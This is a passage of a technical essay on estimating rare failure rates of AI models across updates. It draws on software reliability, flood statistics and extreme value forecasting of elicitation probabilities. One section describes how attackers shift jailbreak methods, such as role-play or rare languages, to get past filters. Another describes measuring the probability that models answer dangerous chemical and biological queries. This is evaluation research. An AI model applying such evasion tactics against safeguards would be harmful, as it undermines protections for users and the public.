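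In *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, Deo (2025) studies extreme losses in insurance and finance and attributes the pessimism of worst-case estimates to distributions with heavier tails than the baseline. Excluding those distributions and fitting the baseline's tail to the data keeps the worst case growing at about the same rate as the real risk. This may suit fire insurance, but for an AI system it rules out by assumption the main worry, which is that an update has created a new way to fail or made an old one much more common.

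The objection is therefore plausible, but it's a claim about how updates behave, and mathematics can't settle it. Settling it would require a series of successive versions, each tested enough to measure the same rare failure, to see how often the rate doubles and how often it grows a hundredfold. Experiments that retest a model after fine-tuning provide some of this evidence. An easier check is to compare how probable each of the old model's recorded failures is under the new model and under the old one. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio that statisticians use as an importance weight. This check would detect an increase in old failures, but it would miss failures that the old model practically never produced.

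### What testing alone can establish

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to verify a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10^10 hours, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

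Butler and Finelli assumed that the failure probability stays constant. They note that if it varied during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately at each point in time, which would take even more testing.

Engineers use reliability growth models for systems that change. As they test a program and fix each bug they find, they record the times between failures, fit a curve to them and use it to predict the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. They extended the curve and estimated that meeting an airliner's requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

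Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to about 70. Common bugs show up before rare ones, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less.

Reliability growth models also assume that fixes work, or at least that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this assumption is not good enough for safety-critical software, because the harm from a bad fix is "unbounded". A repair that changes little code can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio with no upper limit. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has done no harm is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

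AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once and get answers in seconds. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. At 1,000 trials a second, that takes about 35 days, provided every answer can be graded. But a developer who updated the model every month would replace each version before finishing its test.

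### Reusing tests when the requests change

Sometimes an engineer can reuse old tests with a correction. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider a reactor protection system, which must shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Each such occasion is a "demand", and demands fall into classes, such as a rise in pressure or in temperature. The system has passed N tests without a failure, but in use the classes occur in different proportions than in the tests.

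For each class, divide its share of demands in use by its share of the tests, and let S be the largest of these ratios. At 95 percent confidence, the rule-of-three limit of 3/N becomes approximately

3S/N

S is the largest likelihood ratio from the Rényi bound, taken over a handful of classes instead of every possible outcome. In effect, the formula counts only N/S of the N tests.

In their example the system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a limit of 0.001. Only six of those tests, or 0.2 percent, belong to the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of demands, S is 51 and the formula gives a limit of 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040. Six passed tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39 percent within the class, and 39 percent of 10.2 percent is 4 percent.

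The remedy takes few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo add 300 tests of the rarest class, after which a shift of ten percentage points toward any one class raises the limit to at most 0.0022. With 300 extra tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the limit stays at 0.001. An AI developer could do the same by testing rare but dangerous topics far more heavily than their share of current traffic would justify.

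The correction assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same. This is more believable for a pressure rise in a reactor than for "medical questions", which can get harder when a hospital becomes a customer. The correction also doesn't help when the system itself changes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an earlier method that uses the rates at which a program executes each segment of its code instead of classes of demand. A typical language model runs the same code for every request, so this method has no obvious counterpart for language models.

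### Replacing a system with one that should be better

Regulators disagree about whether the old record should count when there are good reasons to expect the new version to be better. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. French railway law lets an operator change a system if the result is "globally at least equivalent" in safety. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simpler approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

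Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find the IEC rule too harsh. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but say that this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before. It is hard to work out how much relevance the record loses.

Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a prior that detailed, so in the conservative version they state only a few beliefs they can defend. The method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

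Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system B that replaces an old system A. Suppose the assessor knows A's failure rate, p_A, and has confidence c that B is no worse. Before any tests of B, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − c · (1 − p_A)

If an assessor believes with probability c that the changed system, B, fails no more often than the original system, A, the remaining probability, 1 − c, is that B is worse. The stated beliefs don't rule out that B then fails every time. If A fails once in a million and the assessor is 99 percent confident, the expected failure rate for B could be just over 1 percent, almost all of it from the 1 percent chance that B is worse.

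A few failure-free tests of B improve this bound greatly, because they rule out the most extreme possibilities. The table applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula to an old system that fails once in a million trials, and shows the new system's highest expected failure rate per million trials.

| Confidence that B is no worse | No tests of B | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
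| 50% | 500,000 | 279 | 29 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 40 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An assessor who knew nothing about A and began by treating every failure rate for B as equally likely would expect about 1,000 failures per million after 1,000 clean tests. An assessor with the old record and 99 percent confidence would expect fewer than 5. An old measurement can therefore greatly lower the expected failure rate, if the confidence is justified.

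A developer who claims 99 percent confidence when the evidence supports only 90 percent understates the limit on the expected failure rate after 1,000 clean tests by a factor of almost nine. The error is worse if B has deteriorated. If B fails once in 1,000 trials, a thousand times as often as A, it still has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests. The developer would then report an expected failure rate of at most 4.7 in a million, about 200 times too low. B would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tests.

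Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the probabilities for A's failure rate as the prior for B, which looks cautious when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one of their examples, A's rate averages about one in 1,000, and B then passes 100,000 tests. Using A's probabilities gives an expected failure rate of 9 in a million for B, but the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 in a million. The lower figure gives too little weight to the possibility that A was very bad and B is only somewhat better, just good enough to pass the tests but still bad enough to matter.

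The bottom row of the table never falls below one in a million, however many tests B passes, because "no worse" allows B to be exactly as bad as A. One way to get a lower figure is to claim some probability that A has no faults, in which case B may have none either. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also relies on prior confidence that a system is fault-free. Such confidence might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it is hard to believe that a language model that samples its answers is fault-free, because it gives some probability to almost any text unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words.

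Salako and colleagues show that more old evidence isn't always better. They imagine a firm that has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. The firm is 90 percent confident, for each city, that the car causes at most one death per 10 billion miles. It wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate in the new city is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. With no earlier record, the firm would need 75.5 million miles without a death in the new city.

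Now suppose the firm is 95 percent confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. Under their formula, 75.5 million clean miles in the old city reduce the requirement in the new one to about 51 million. The requirement is lowest, at 17 million, with 460 million old miles. With 10 billion old miles it rises to 112 million, which is more than the firm would need with no old miles at all. Such a long clean record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city, but the firm's beliefs don't rule out that it is much worse in the new one. If the firm is only 80 percent confident, the old miles don't help at all, and it needs at least 87 million new ones.

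How much of the old measurement still applies then depends on where the confidence comes from. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where an assessor had put a number on it. Salako and colleagues give one strong argument, for a change that only adds an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. Any input that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail, so the failure rate can't rise, apart from unforeseen side effects. An AI developer who adds an output filter to an unchanged model can make the same argument.

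For retraining, the developer has no such argument and must rely on a track record. If none of 20 earlier updates had raised the rate of serious failures, the chance that the next one raises it could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence and assuming that the updates are comparable. With c at 86 percent, 1,000 tests of the new model without a serious failure would support a limit of about 58 failures in a million. Justifying a c of 99 percent would take about 300 updates with no increase in the rate, and the developer would have had to measure the rare failure before and after each one.

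## What flood records showed about assuming a constant risk

We would need a record of hundreds of earlier updates to justify 99 percent confidence that an update has done no harm. Hydrologists have records on that scale. They know the highest flow of each year for more than a thousand US rivers, going back several decades and, for some rivers, more than a century. During that time people dammed the rivers, built cities beside them and warmed the climate. Since 2008 hydrologists have argued about whether to keep assuming a constant flood risk, and in 2017 one group tested the alternatives on 1,250 of these records.

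### The claim that stationarity is dead

In 2008 Chris Milly of the US Geological Survey and six colleagues published *Stationarity is dead* in *Science*. They argued that because of climate change a river's yearly flow no longer comes from one fixed distribution, and that planners should stop assuming it does. Warmer air holds more water, which changes how hard it rains, how much snow the mountains store and how fast the ground dries.

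When a city spreads or a dam goes up, hydrologists can estimate the effect on a river from what they know about its basin, using methods they developed in other basins and can check against past cases. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) argue that global warming is a different kind of problem because it affects every basin at once, including uninhabited ones, and there is no other Earth to experiment on. It is also slow and, so far, weak compared with natural variation, so planners have to act before they can observe its effects well.

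In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari counted 1,350 papers that contained the phrase by March 2014, and only four that asked whether it was true. They thought most of those papers misused the word "nonstationary". A river can rise and fall in a stationary process, as long as the probability law behind it stays the same. A process is nonstationary when that law changes as a definite function of time, which a modeler has to be able to write down. They therefore propose calling a process nonstationary only if the change can be predicted in deterministic terms. A modeler who can't predict the change should treat it as one more source of randomness, in a stationary model with a wider spread.

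This distinction affects what an engineer builds. A nonstationary model attributes more of the past variation to a known cause and less to chance. If that cause is not real, the model understates the risk.

### How a constant process can look like a trend

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari illustrate this by simulating 1,000 values from a process that never changes and treating the first 150 as the past. Those 150 values contain a large jump at time 70 and a smaller drop at time 120. Common practice would be to conclude that the process had changed twice and to fit a separate distribution to each of the three periods. The full series shows that the local average moves up and down at random around one global average.

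Wet years tend to follow wet years, and wet decades tend to follow wet decades. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence. With enough of it, a short record from a stationary process can easily appear to have a trend. Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn raised this objection to Milly's article in *Stationarity: Wanted dead or alive?* (2011), as did Nicholas Matalas in a 2012 comment.

The size of the effect is surprising. In a standard model of persistence, the average of n years has a standard error of

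σ / n^(1−H)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly values. H, the Hurst coefficient, is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence gets stronger. For 100 independent years, the standard error of the average is 0.1σ. If H is 0.8, the standard error rises to 0.4σ, so the 100-year record estimates the average only about as precisely as six independent years would.

Suppose a statistician splits the 100-year record in half and checks whether the average has changed, using a test that assumes independent years. The test should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but if H is 0.8, it gives one 38 percent of the time.

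Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would forecast such a series differently depending on the horizon. For the near future, they would use the current local average and a reduced spread, because the local average will probably last a while. For the distant future, they would use the global average and the full spread, because by then the process could be at any of its levels. An AI developer could similarly use the current model's failure rate until the next release, and the range of rates across many models after that.

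The full spread is hard to find. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari know it for their own series because they wrote the process that generated it. Someone with only the first 150 values has seen two jumps, which is little evidence about how large such jumps usually are. A developer who has measured the rate of a rare failure in three models has also seen only two jumps, one between each model and the next.

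Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept nonstationary models when the modeler has derived the function of time by reasoning instead of fitting it to the data, and has checked it against data not used to build the model. Planned changes, such as a new dam, can qualify. They also suggest adjusting the old record to the new conditions, for example by calculating what earlier flows would have been with the dam in place.

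### A real trend can also go unnoticed

Milly and colleagues replied in 2015 that they had never meant to abolish stationary statistics. A nonstationary process can contain a stationary one, as in

Z(t) = a(t) + b(t) · z(t)

where z is stationary noise, and a and b are functions of time that describe, for instance, the effect of warming. By the death of stationarity they meant that Z, the actual flow of the river, no longer has a fixed distribution.

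Their more important point concerns the opposite error, which is to assume there is no trend because a test didn't find one. They agree that persistence makes it very hard to reject stationarity from flood records alone. But they conclude that failing to detect a trend is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, and that there are good physical reasons to expect one.

The 100-year record example also supports them. Suppose the average rose by 0.4σ halfway through the record. If yearly peaks follow a normal distribution, the old 100-year flood now comes about every 37 years. A test corrected for persistence, so that it gives false alarms only 5 percent of the time, will detect this rise in just 14 percent of records. In the other 86 percent, the town keeps a flood wall that will overflow nearly three times as often as planned.

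Among Milly and colleagues' critics, Lins and Cohn had suggested allowing for more uncertainty because of climate change, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari had recommended "admitting stationarity (and larger uncertainty)". Milly and colleagues answered this advice by arguing that if the spread is larger in the future than it was in the past, the distribution has changed, which is nonstationarity. This argument works against a model with a wider spread for the future than for the past, but not against the simulated series, where the wide spread applies to all 1,000 values.

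Both sides think a flood record can't settle the matter by itself, and both want a physical reason for any trend. They differ over what to do when they have good reason to expect a change but no reliable forecast of its size. Milly and colleagues would use climate models' projections as samples of possible futures and allow for the models' errors. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would keep a stationary model and widen its uncertainty.

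A developer who has just retrained a model likewise has good reason to think that the rate of rare failures has changed, but nobody can forecast by how much.

### What a trend model costs

A nonstationary model has more parameters to estimate from the same data. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014), describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If the trend is real and the model describes it properly, the estimates will be less biased but will scatter more widely. If the model gets the trend wrong, both bias and variance will increase.

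A simple case shows how large the error can be. An engineer has 50 independent years of flood peaks from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The engineer can estimate the average peak by taking the plain average, by fitting a straight line and reading its value at the end of the record, or by extending that line another 50 years. The last column gives the true return period of the engineer's "100-year flood" if the estimated average is one standard error too low or too high.

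| Method | Standard error of the average | True return period of the "100-year flood" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.14σ | 69 to 147 years |
| Trend line, read at the end of the record | 0.28σ | 49 to 218 years |
| Trend line, extended 50 years | 0.74σ | 18 to about 930 years |

The line gives a better estimate than the plain average only if the true trend exceeds about half a standard deviation over the 50-year record. Even then, the last row also depends on the trend continuing unchanged for another 50 years, which is uncertain.

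Ignoring a real change can also lead to large errors in estimated risk. In *Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records*, Villarini, Smith and colleagues (2009) studied Little Sugar Creek, which drains the center of Charlotte, North Carolina. They took the 100-year flood from a constant-risk model and recalculated its return period with a model whose parameters vary smoothly over time. The new return period was more than 5,000 years in 1957 and almost 8 years in 2007. If that is right, such floods were more than ten times as likely in 2007 as the constant-risk model implied.

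In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby reanalyzed this creek and two other rivers, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They conclude that when hydrologists choose a nonstationary model by fitting it to the flood record, uncertainty about the model's form can cancel any gain in accuracy. A wrong form can easily give physically impossible results. They would use a nonstationary model only where a well-defined mechanism will keep operating for the whole design life. Otherwise they recommend a stationary model with realistic error bars that allow for persistence.

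Charlotte's growth is a well-defined mechanism for past changes in the creek, since the pavement is there to see. It is a much weaker guide to the next 50 years, because the city could run out of land to build on, or could build drains and retention ponds. An engineer could therefore accept that the creek has changed without assuming it will keep changing at the same rate.

### A test on 1,250 flood records

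Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, tested that compromise. They took 1,250 US records of yearly peak flow and split each one in half. They fitted their models to the first half and used the second half only to score the predictions. All the models used the log-Pearson Type III distribution, a skewed curve fitted to the logarithms of the flows, and Luke and colleagues estimated its parameters by Bayesian inference. They compared three predictions:

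- The stationary model fits one constant distribution to the whole first half and assumes that it still holds in the second.
- The nonstationary model fits a trend to the first half and extends it through the second.
- The updated stationary model fits the same trend but stops it at the end of the first half, and assumes that the distribution stays constant from then on.

The plain stationary model did best over all the records, and extending the trend was rarely the best choice. But where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half, the updated model was strongly preferable to both of the others. Luke and colleagues recommend the updated model for estimating current flood risk in such basins, and in their subtitle they describe the result as evidence for "an updated stationarity thesis".

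This is better evidence than the earlier arguments because it tests the models on floods that were not in the data used to fit them. It also agrees with the table above. Stopping the trend at the end of the record removes most of the bias from past changes and avoids the huge errors of extrapolation.

The test is limited as a guide to rare failures, because if the second half of a record is 40 years long, there is only a 33 percent chance that it contains even one 100-year flood. The scores for a single river therefore depend mostly on ordinary floods, and a model can predict those well while getting the extremes wrong. A later study of US rivers, *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, likewise reports an improvement for moderate floods.

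The test also can't rule out future trends unlike those in the past. Milly and colleagues argued that warming will have larger effects in coming decades than it has had so far. Comparing the first and second halves of old records mostly measures how well each method would have worked in the twentieth century.

Vogel and Kroll (2020) say hydrologists must update their estimates to current conditions when documented changes in land use or water infrastructure have clearly altered a river, but should not adopt a nonstationary model on the evidence of the flood record alone. This advice agrees with Luke and colleagues' result.

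### What flood agencies do now

US federal guidance still assumes stationarity for most rivers. According to USGS's *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023), the standard guidelines for estimating flood frequency, Bulletin 17C, assume that yearly peaks have a constant mean, variance and skew in basins without major alterations such as dams or urbanization. Engineers use the resulting estimates to design bridges and culverts and to draw floodplain maps. British practice is similar. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* found that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all rely on stationarity, and that mean sea level is the only variable practitioners don't routinely treat as stationary. The rise in sea level is steady and has a known cause, so it comes closest to meeting Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's conditions.

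The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the United States' tables of how often heavy rain of a given depth should fall. The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity, but its successor, Atlas 15, will not. NOAA plans to publish Atlas 15 in two volumes. Volume 1 will estimate present-day frequencies from historical data after allowing for trends, much as the updated stationary model does. Volume 2 will project those estimates as far as 2100 by multiplying them by factors from climate models, which is closer to what Milly and colleagues wanted. NOAA's questionnaire for reviewers asks which levels of global warming they would use, from 1.5 to 5°C. An engineer could then look up the rainfall for a 2°C world without having to predict when warming will reach 2°C.

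NOAA released a pilot for Montana in September 2024, and *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview* (Smith, 2025) reported differences of up to 20 percent from Atlas 14. At that time NOAA intended to drop the second volume. The Trump administration paused the contracts for about a month in 2025, but ASFPM's *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* reports that by that August NOAA had confirmed both volumes would go forward. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (May 2026) expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states by September 2026, several months later than first planned. The estimates must then go through public review before they can replace Atlas 14. Meanwhile, NOAA was still finishing a new volume of Atlas 14 for states on the East Coast.

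Eighteen years after the article in *Science*, the agencies mostly do what Luke and colleagues' test supports. They assume a constant risk, update it after known changes, and project a trend only where there is a physical reason to expect one.

### How far the comparison with rivers holds

Hydrologists often have to guess from the flows themselves when a river changed, and persistence makes such guesses unreliable. AI developers know the day a new model replaced the old one, so they do not need to search the failure record for a jump. Users and outside researchers may not know the date, in which case they have the same problem as hydrologists.

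Retraining a model, like building a dam, is a planned change with a known date. An engineer can calculate how a dam will change a flood from the size of its reservoir and the rules for releasing water, but nobody can calculate from a model's new weights how often it will fail. Retraining therefore does not meet Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's condition that the modeler derive the change by reasoning. For AI, their rule and Luke and colleagues' results both support measuring again after each change rather than extending a trend across it.

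Developers can also give the old and new versions of a model the same requests, whereas hydrologists, as Milly and colleagues complained, have no other Earths to experiment on. This is like adjusting an old flood record to account for a new dam, except that the developer can observe the new answers instead of calculating them. It also removes most of the problem of persistence, because the developer can generate each answer afresh, while hydrologists have to wait for wet and dry decades to average out. Persistence still affects the requests, since fashions, news and shared tricks can keep the mix of users unusual for weeks. Replaying old requests also can't show what people will ask next.

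AI lacks a century of records, but a century of yearly flood peaks is only 100 trials, and a popular chatbot answers far more requests than that every minute. At a billion queries a day, the developer could measure a new rate for a one-in-a-million failure within hours, if it could recognize the failures.

Hydrologists can also fail to recognize extreme events in their data. NOAA staff found that an archive listed 1.10 inches of rain for Murfreesboro, North Carolina, during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, when 11.10 inches had fallen. Such an error can significantly distort the estimated frequency of extreme rain, because the estimate depends heavily on the few largest values. Similarly, if an automated judge misses half of an AI system's serious failures, the apparent return period doubles. These failures can be harder to detect than a flood, which an untrained observer can recognize, because a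 harmful answer among a billion others may leave no trace.

AI lacks a large set of comparable changes. Luke and colleagues could work out which method predicts best because they had 1,250 records to test the methods on. A similar study of AI could collect many pairs of successive versions and predict the newer version's failure rate from the older version's rate, from the trend over earlier versions, and from a short new test. With only a few pairs, chance would decide which method did best. There is also less reason to pool results across AI models. A method that works on rivers in Ohio will probably work in Indiana because the same physical processes cause floods in both, but two successive AI models may differ in size, training data and training method at the same time.

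### Attackers who respond to the defenses

Raising a flood wall doesn't change how hard it rains, but some users try to make an AI system fail, and they change their methods when the developer blocks the old ones.

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by assigning probabilities to the events that lead to it, and some analysts had applied the same method to terrorism. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued that this is generally unjustified, because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they choose a target. The probability of an attack therefore depends on what the attackers know, which may include things the defenders don't. Even well-trained, unbiased experts can give probabilities that differ greatly from those the attackers will act on, and a defender who relies on the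 experts' figures may leave other targets exposed. Brown and Cox recommended looking for defenses that work reasonably well whatever the attackers know.

Suppose 90 percent of attackers on an AI system use role-play and 10 percent write in a rare language, and that each method works on 5 percent of attempts. The developer adds a filter that cuts the success rate of role-play to 0.5 percent. If the attackers keep using the same methods, the overall success rate falls to 0.95 percent. If they all notice the filter and switch to the rare language, the rate returns to 5 percent, about five times what the developer would have forecast, even though every measurement was correct.

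The overall failure rate is p = Σ D(x) · e(x), where D is the mix of situations and e is the chance of failure in each. Flood modelers assume that D is independent of e, but attackers shift D toward the requests with the highest e. If attackers knew e perfectly, the overall failure rate under attack would equal the success rate of the best attack, and the developer could learn almost nothing about that rate from the average over a test set.

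This is a strong objection to a single failure rate that covers everyone, but narrower rates can still be useful. Most people who get a harmful or false answer were not trying to get one, and their requests don't change in response to the filters in this way. A measured rate of accidental failures can therefore be as informative as a flood frequency, with the same need to update it. For attacks, a developer can still measure how often a stated method succeeds within a stated number of attempts. This measures the defense without assuming how many people will attack, but it becomes out of date when someone invents a better method.

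Terrorist attacks are also rare, so Brown and Cox's defenders had few to learn from, but people attack popular AI systems all the time, and developers can watch how the attacks change. The record might look like Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's simulation, with a jump when a new trick spreads and a drop when the developer blocks it. After enough jumps, a developer could estimate how often they come and how large they usually are, and treat the whole sequence as stationary. That would work for small, frequent jumps, but not for the first trick that makes a catastrophic failure easy, because no earlier jump in the record would be like it.

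## Forecasting rare failures by extrapolating the tail of test results

A hydrologist with 50 years of records can estimate the 100-year flood by fitting a curve to the largest flows and extending it. An AI developer who has tested a model on 1,000 queries could forecast failures in 100,000 the same way, using a measure of how close each query came to causing a failure. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed such a measure and checked the extended curve's predictions. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

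### Three kinds of tail

Choose a high threshold t and keep only the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which those values exceed t come to follow one family of curves as t rises, whatever the rest of the data look like. This is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > t + y, given Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If S(t) is the share of all values above t, the level that one value in n exceeds is

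z_n = t + (σ/ξ) · { [n · S(t)]^ξ − 1 }

The sign of ξ decides which of three types the tail belongs to. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy (the Fréchet type), and a new maximum can exceed the old one by a wide margin. Disaster losses appear to have heavy tails. In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) studied 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union, and found that the costliest 5 percent of losses made up 64 percent of the total. When ξ is negative (the Weibull type), there is a highest possible value, and new maxima gradually approach it.

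The Gumbel type, with ξ = 0, lies between the heavy-tailed and bounded types, and its formula is e^(−y/σ). Every additional σ makes a value rarer by the same factor, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line as the level rises. Each time n grows tenfold, z_n rises by about 2.3σ. These steps get longer with a heavy tail and shorter with a bounded one.

The Gumbel type is convenient for forecasting because a straight line can be described with only two numbers. But the theory describes a limit, and a real sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the limit to apply. Lowering the threshold gives more points to fit but makes the approximation worse, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out.

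### Putting a number on a near miss

An ordinary safety test records only a pass or a fail for each query, so if all 1,000 queries pass, the results have no tail to extrapolate. A query's elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer from the model, is more informative. The model may refuse two queries in a test even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-ten-thousand chance, which is 100 times higher.

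The probabilities still need a scale on which their tail might be straight. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. Extending the logarithm of p in a straight line gives 10^-2 for 10,000 queries, 1 for 100,000 and 100 for a million, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues take logarithms twice, to get what they call the elicitation score:

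ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line in ψ never gives a probability above 1. In the example, −ln p shrinks from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. A constant step in ψ means that −ln p keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
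| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The actual method uses ten points instead of two. It takes the ten highest scores in the test, estimates the share S of queries that score above each one, and fits the line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

by least squares. The slope a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast for n queries, −(ln n + b)/a.

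Jones and colleagues argue that the tail might be straight on this scale by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training. In training, the model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right text, falls roughly as a power of the computation spent. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so −ln p might fall as a power of the number of queries. They offer this as an intuition, and it has to be checked for a given model and set of queries.

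The same line gives three forecasts. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, this risk is 1.7 percent for 100,000 queries.

The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. To find it, the forecaster reads the line in the other direction, from threshold to share. In the example, the return period is about 2.6 million queries for a query that would produce the behavior more than 10 percent of the time, and 2.4 billion for one that would produce it more than half the time.

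The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random. They use measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries too rare to appear in the test. In the example, the average failure rate is about 1.3 per million queries, a return period of about 750,000 queries. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is then about 12 percent, seven times the risk from the single worst query, because many less dangerous queries also contribute.

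### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, all of which the tested models should refuse to answer. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so they usually calculated the probability that a tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before safety training.

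They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the actual value. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

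| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably matter little in practice. The average error in the probability itself was under 0.02, and a forecast of one in a trillion for a query whose true chance is one in a billion counts as a miss of three powers of ten.

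For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail forecasts' average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly improved the baseline.

A good part of the forecast error comes from chance in which test queries are drawn. The error fell by half when Jones and colleagues averaged their behavior-frequency forecasts over 1,000 randomly drawn test sets, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

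Using one fixed sentence is a weakness, as Angell and colleagues also point out. A model can express the same information in countless wordings, so the probability of one sentence greatly understates the probability of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key word from the harmful information. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. When no test query produced a key word more than half the time but some later query did, the method had forecast this 75 percent of the time. This is better evidence than the main tests because it measures something closer to real harm, but it covers only 10,000 queries.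 The next section describes ways of estimating elicitation probabilities that need less compute, which could extend the test to more queries.

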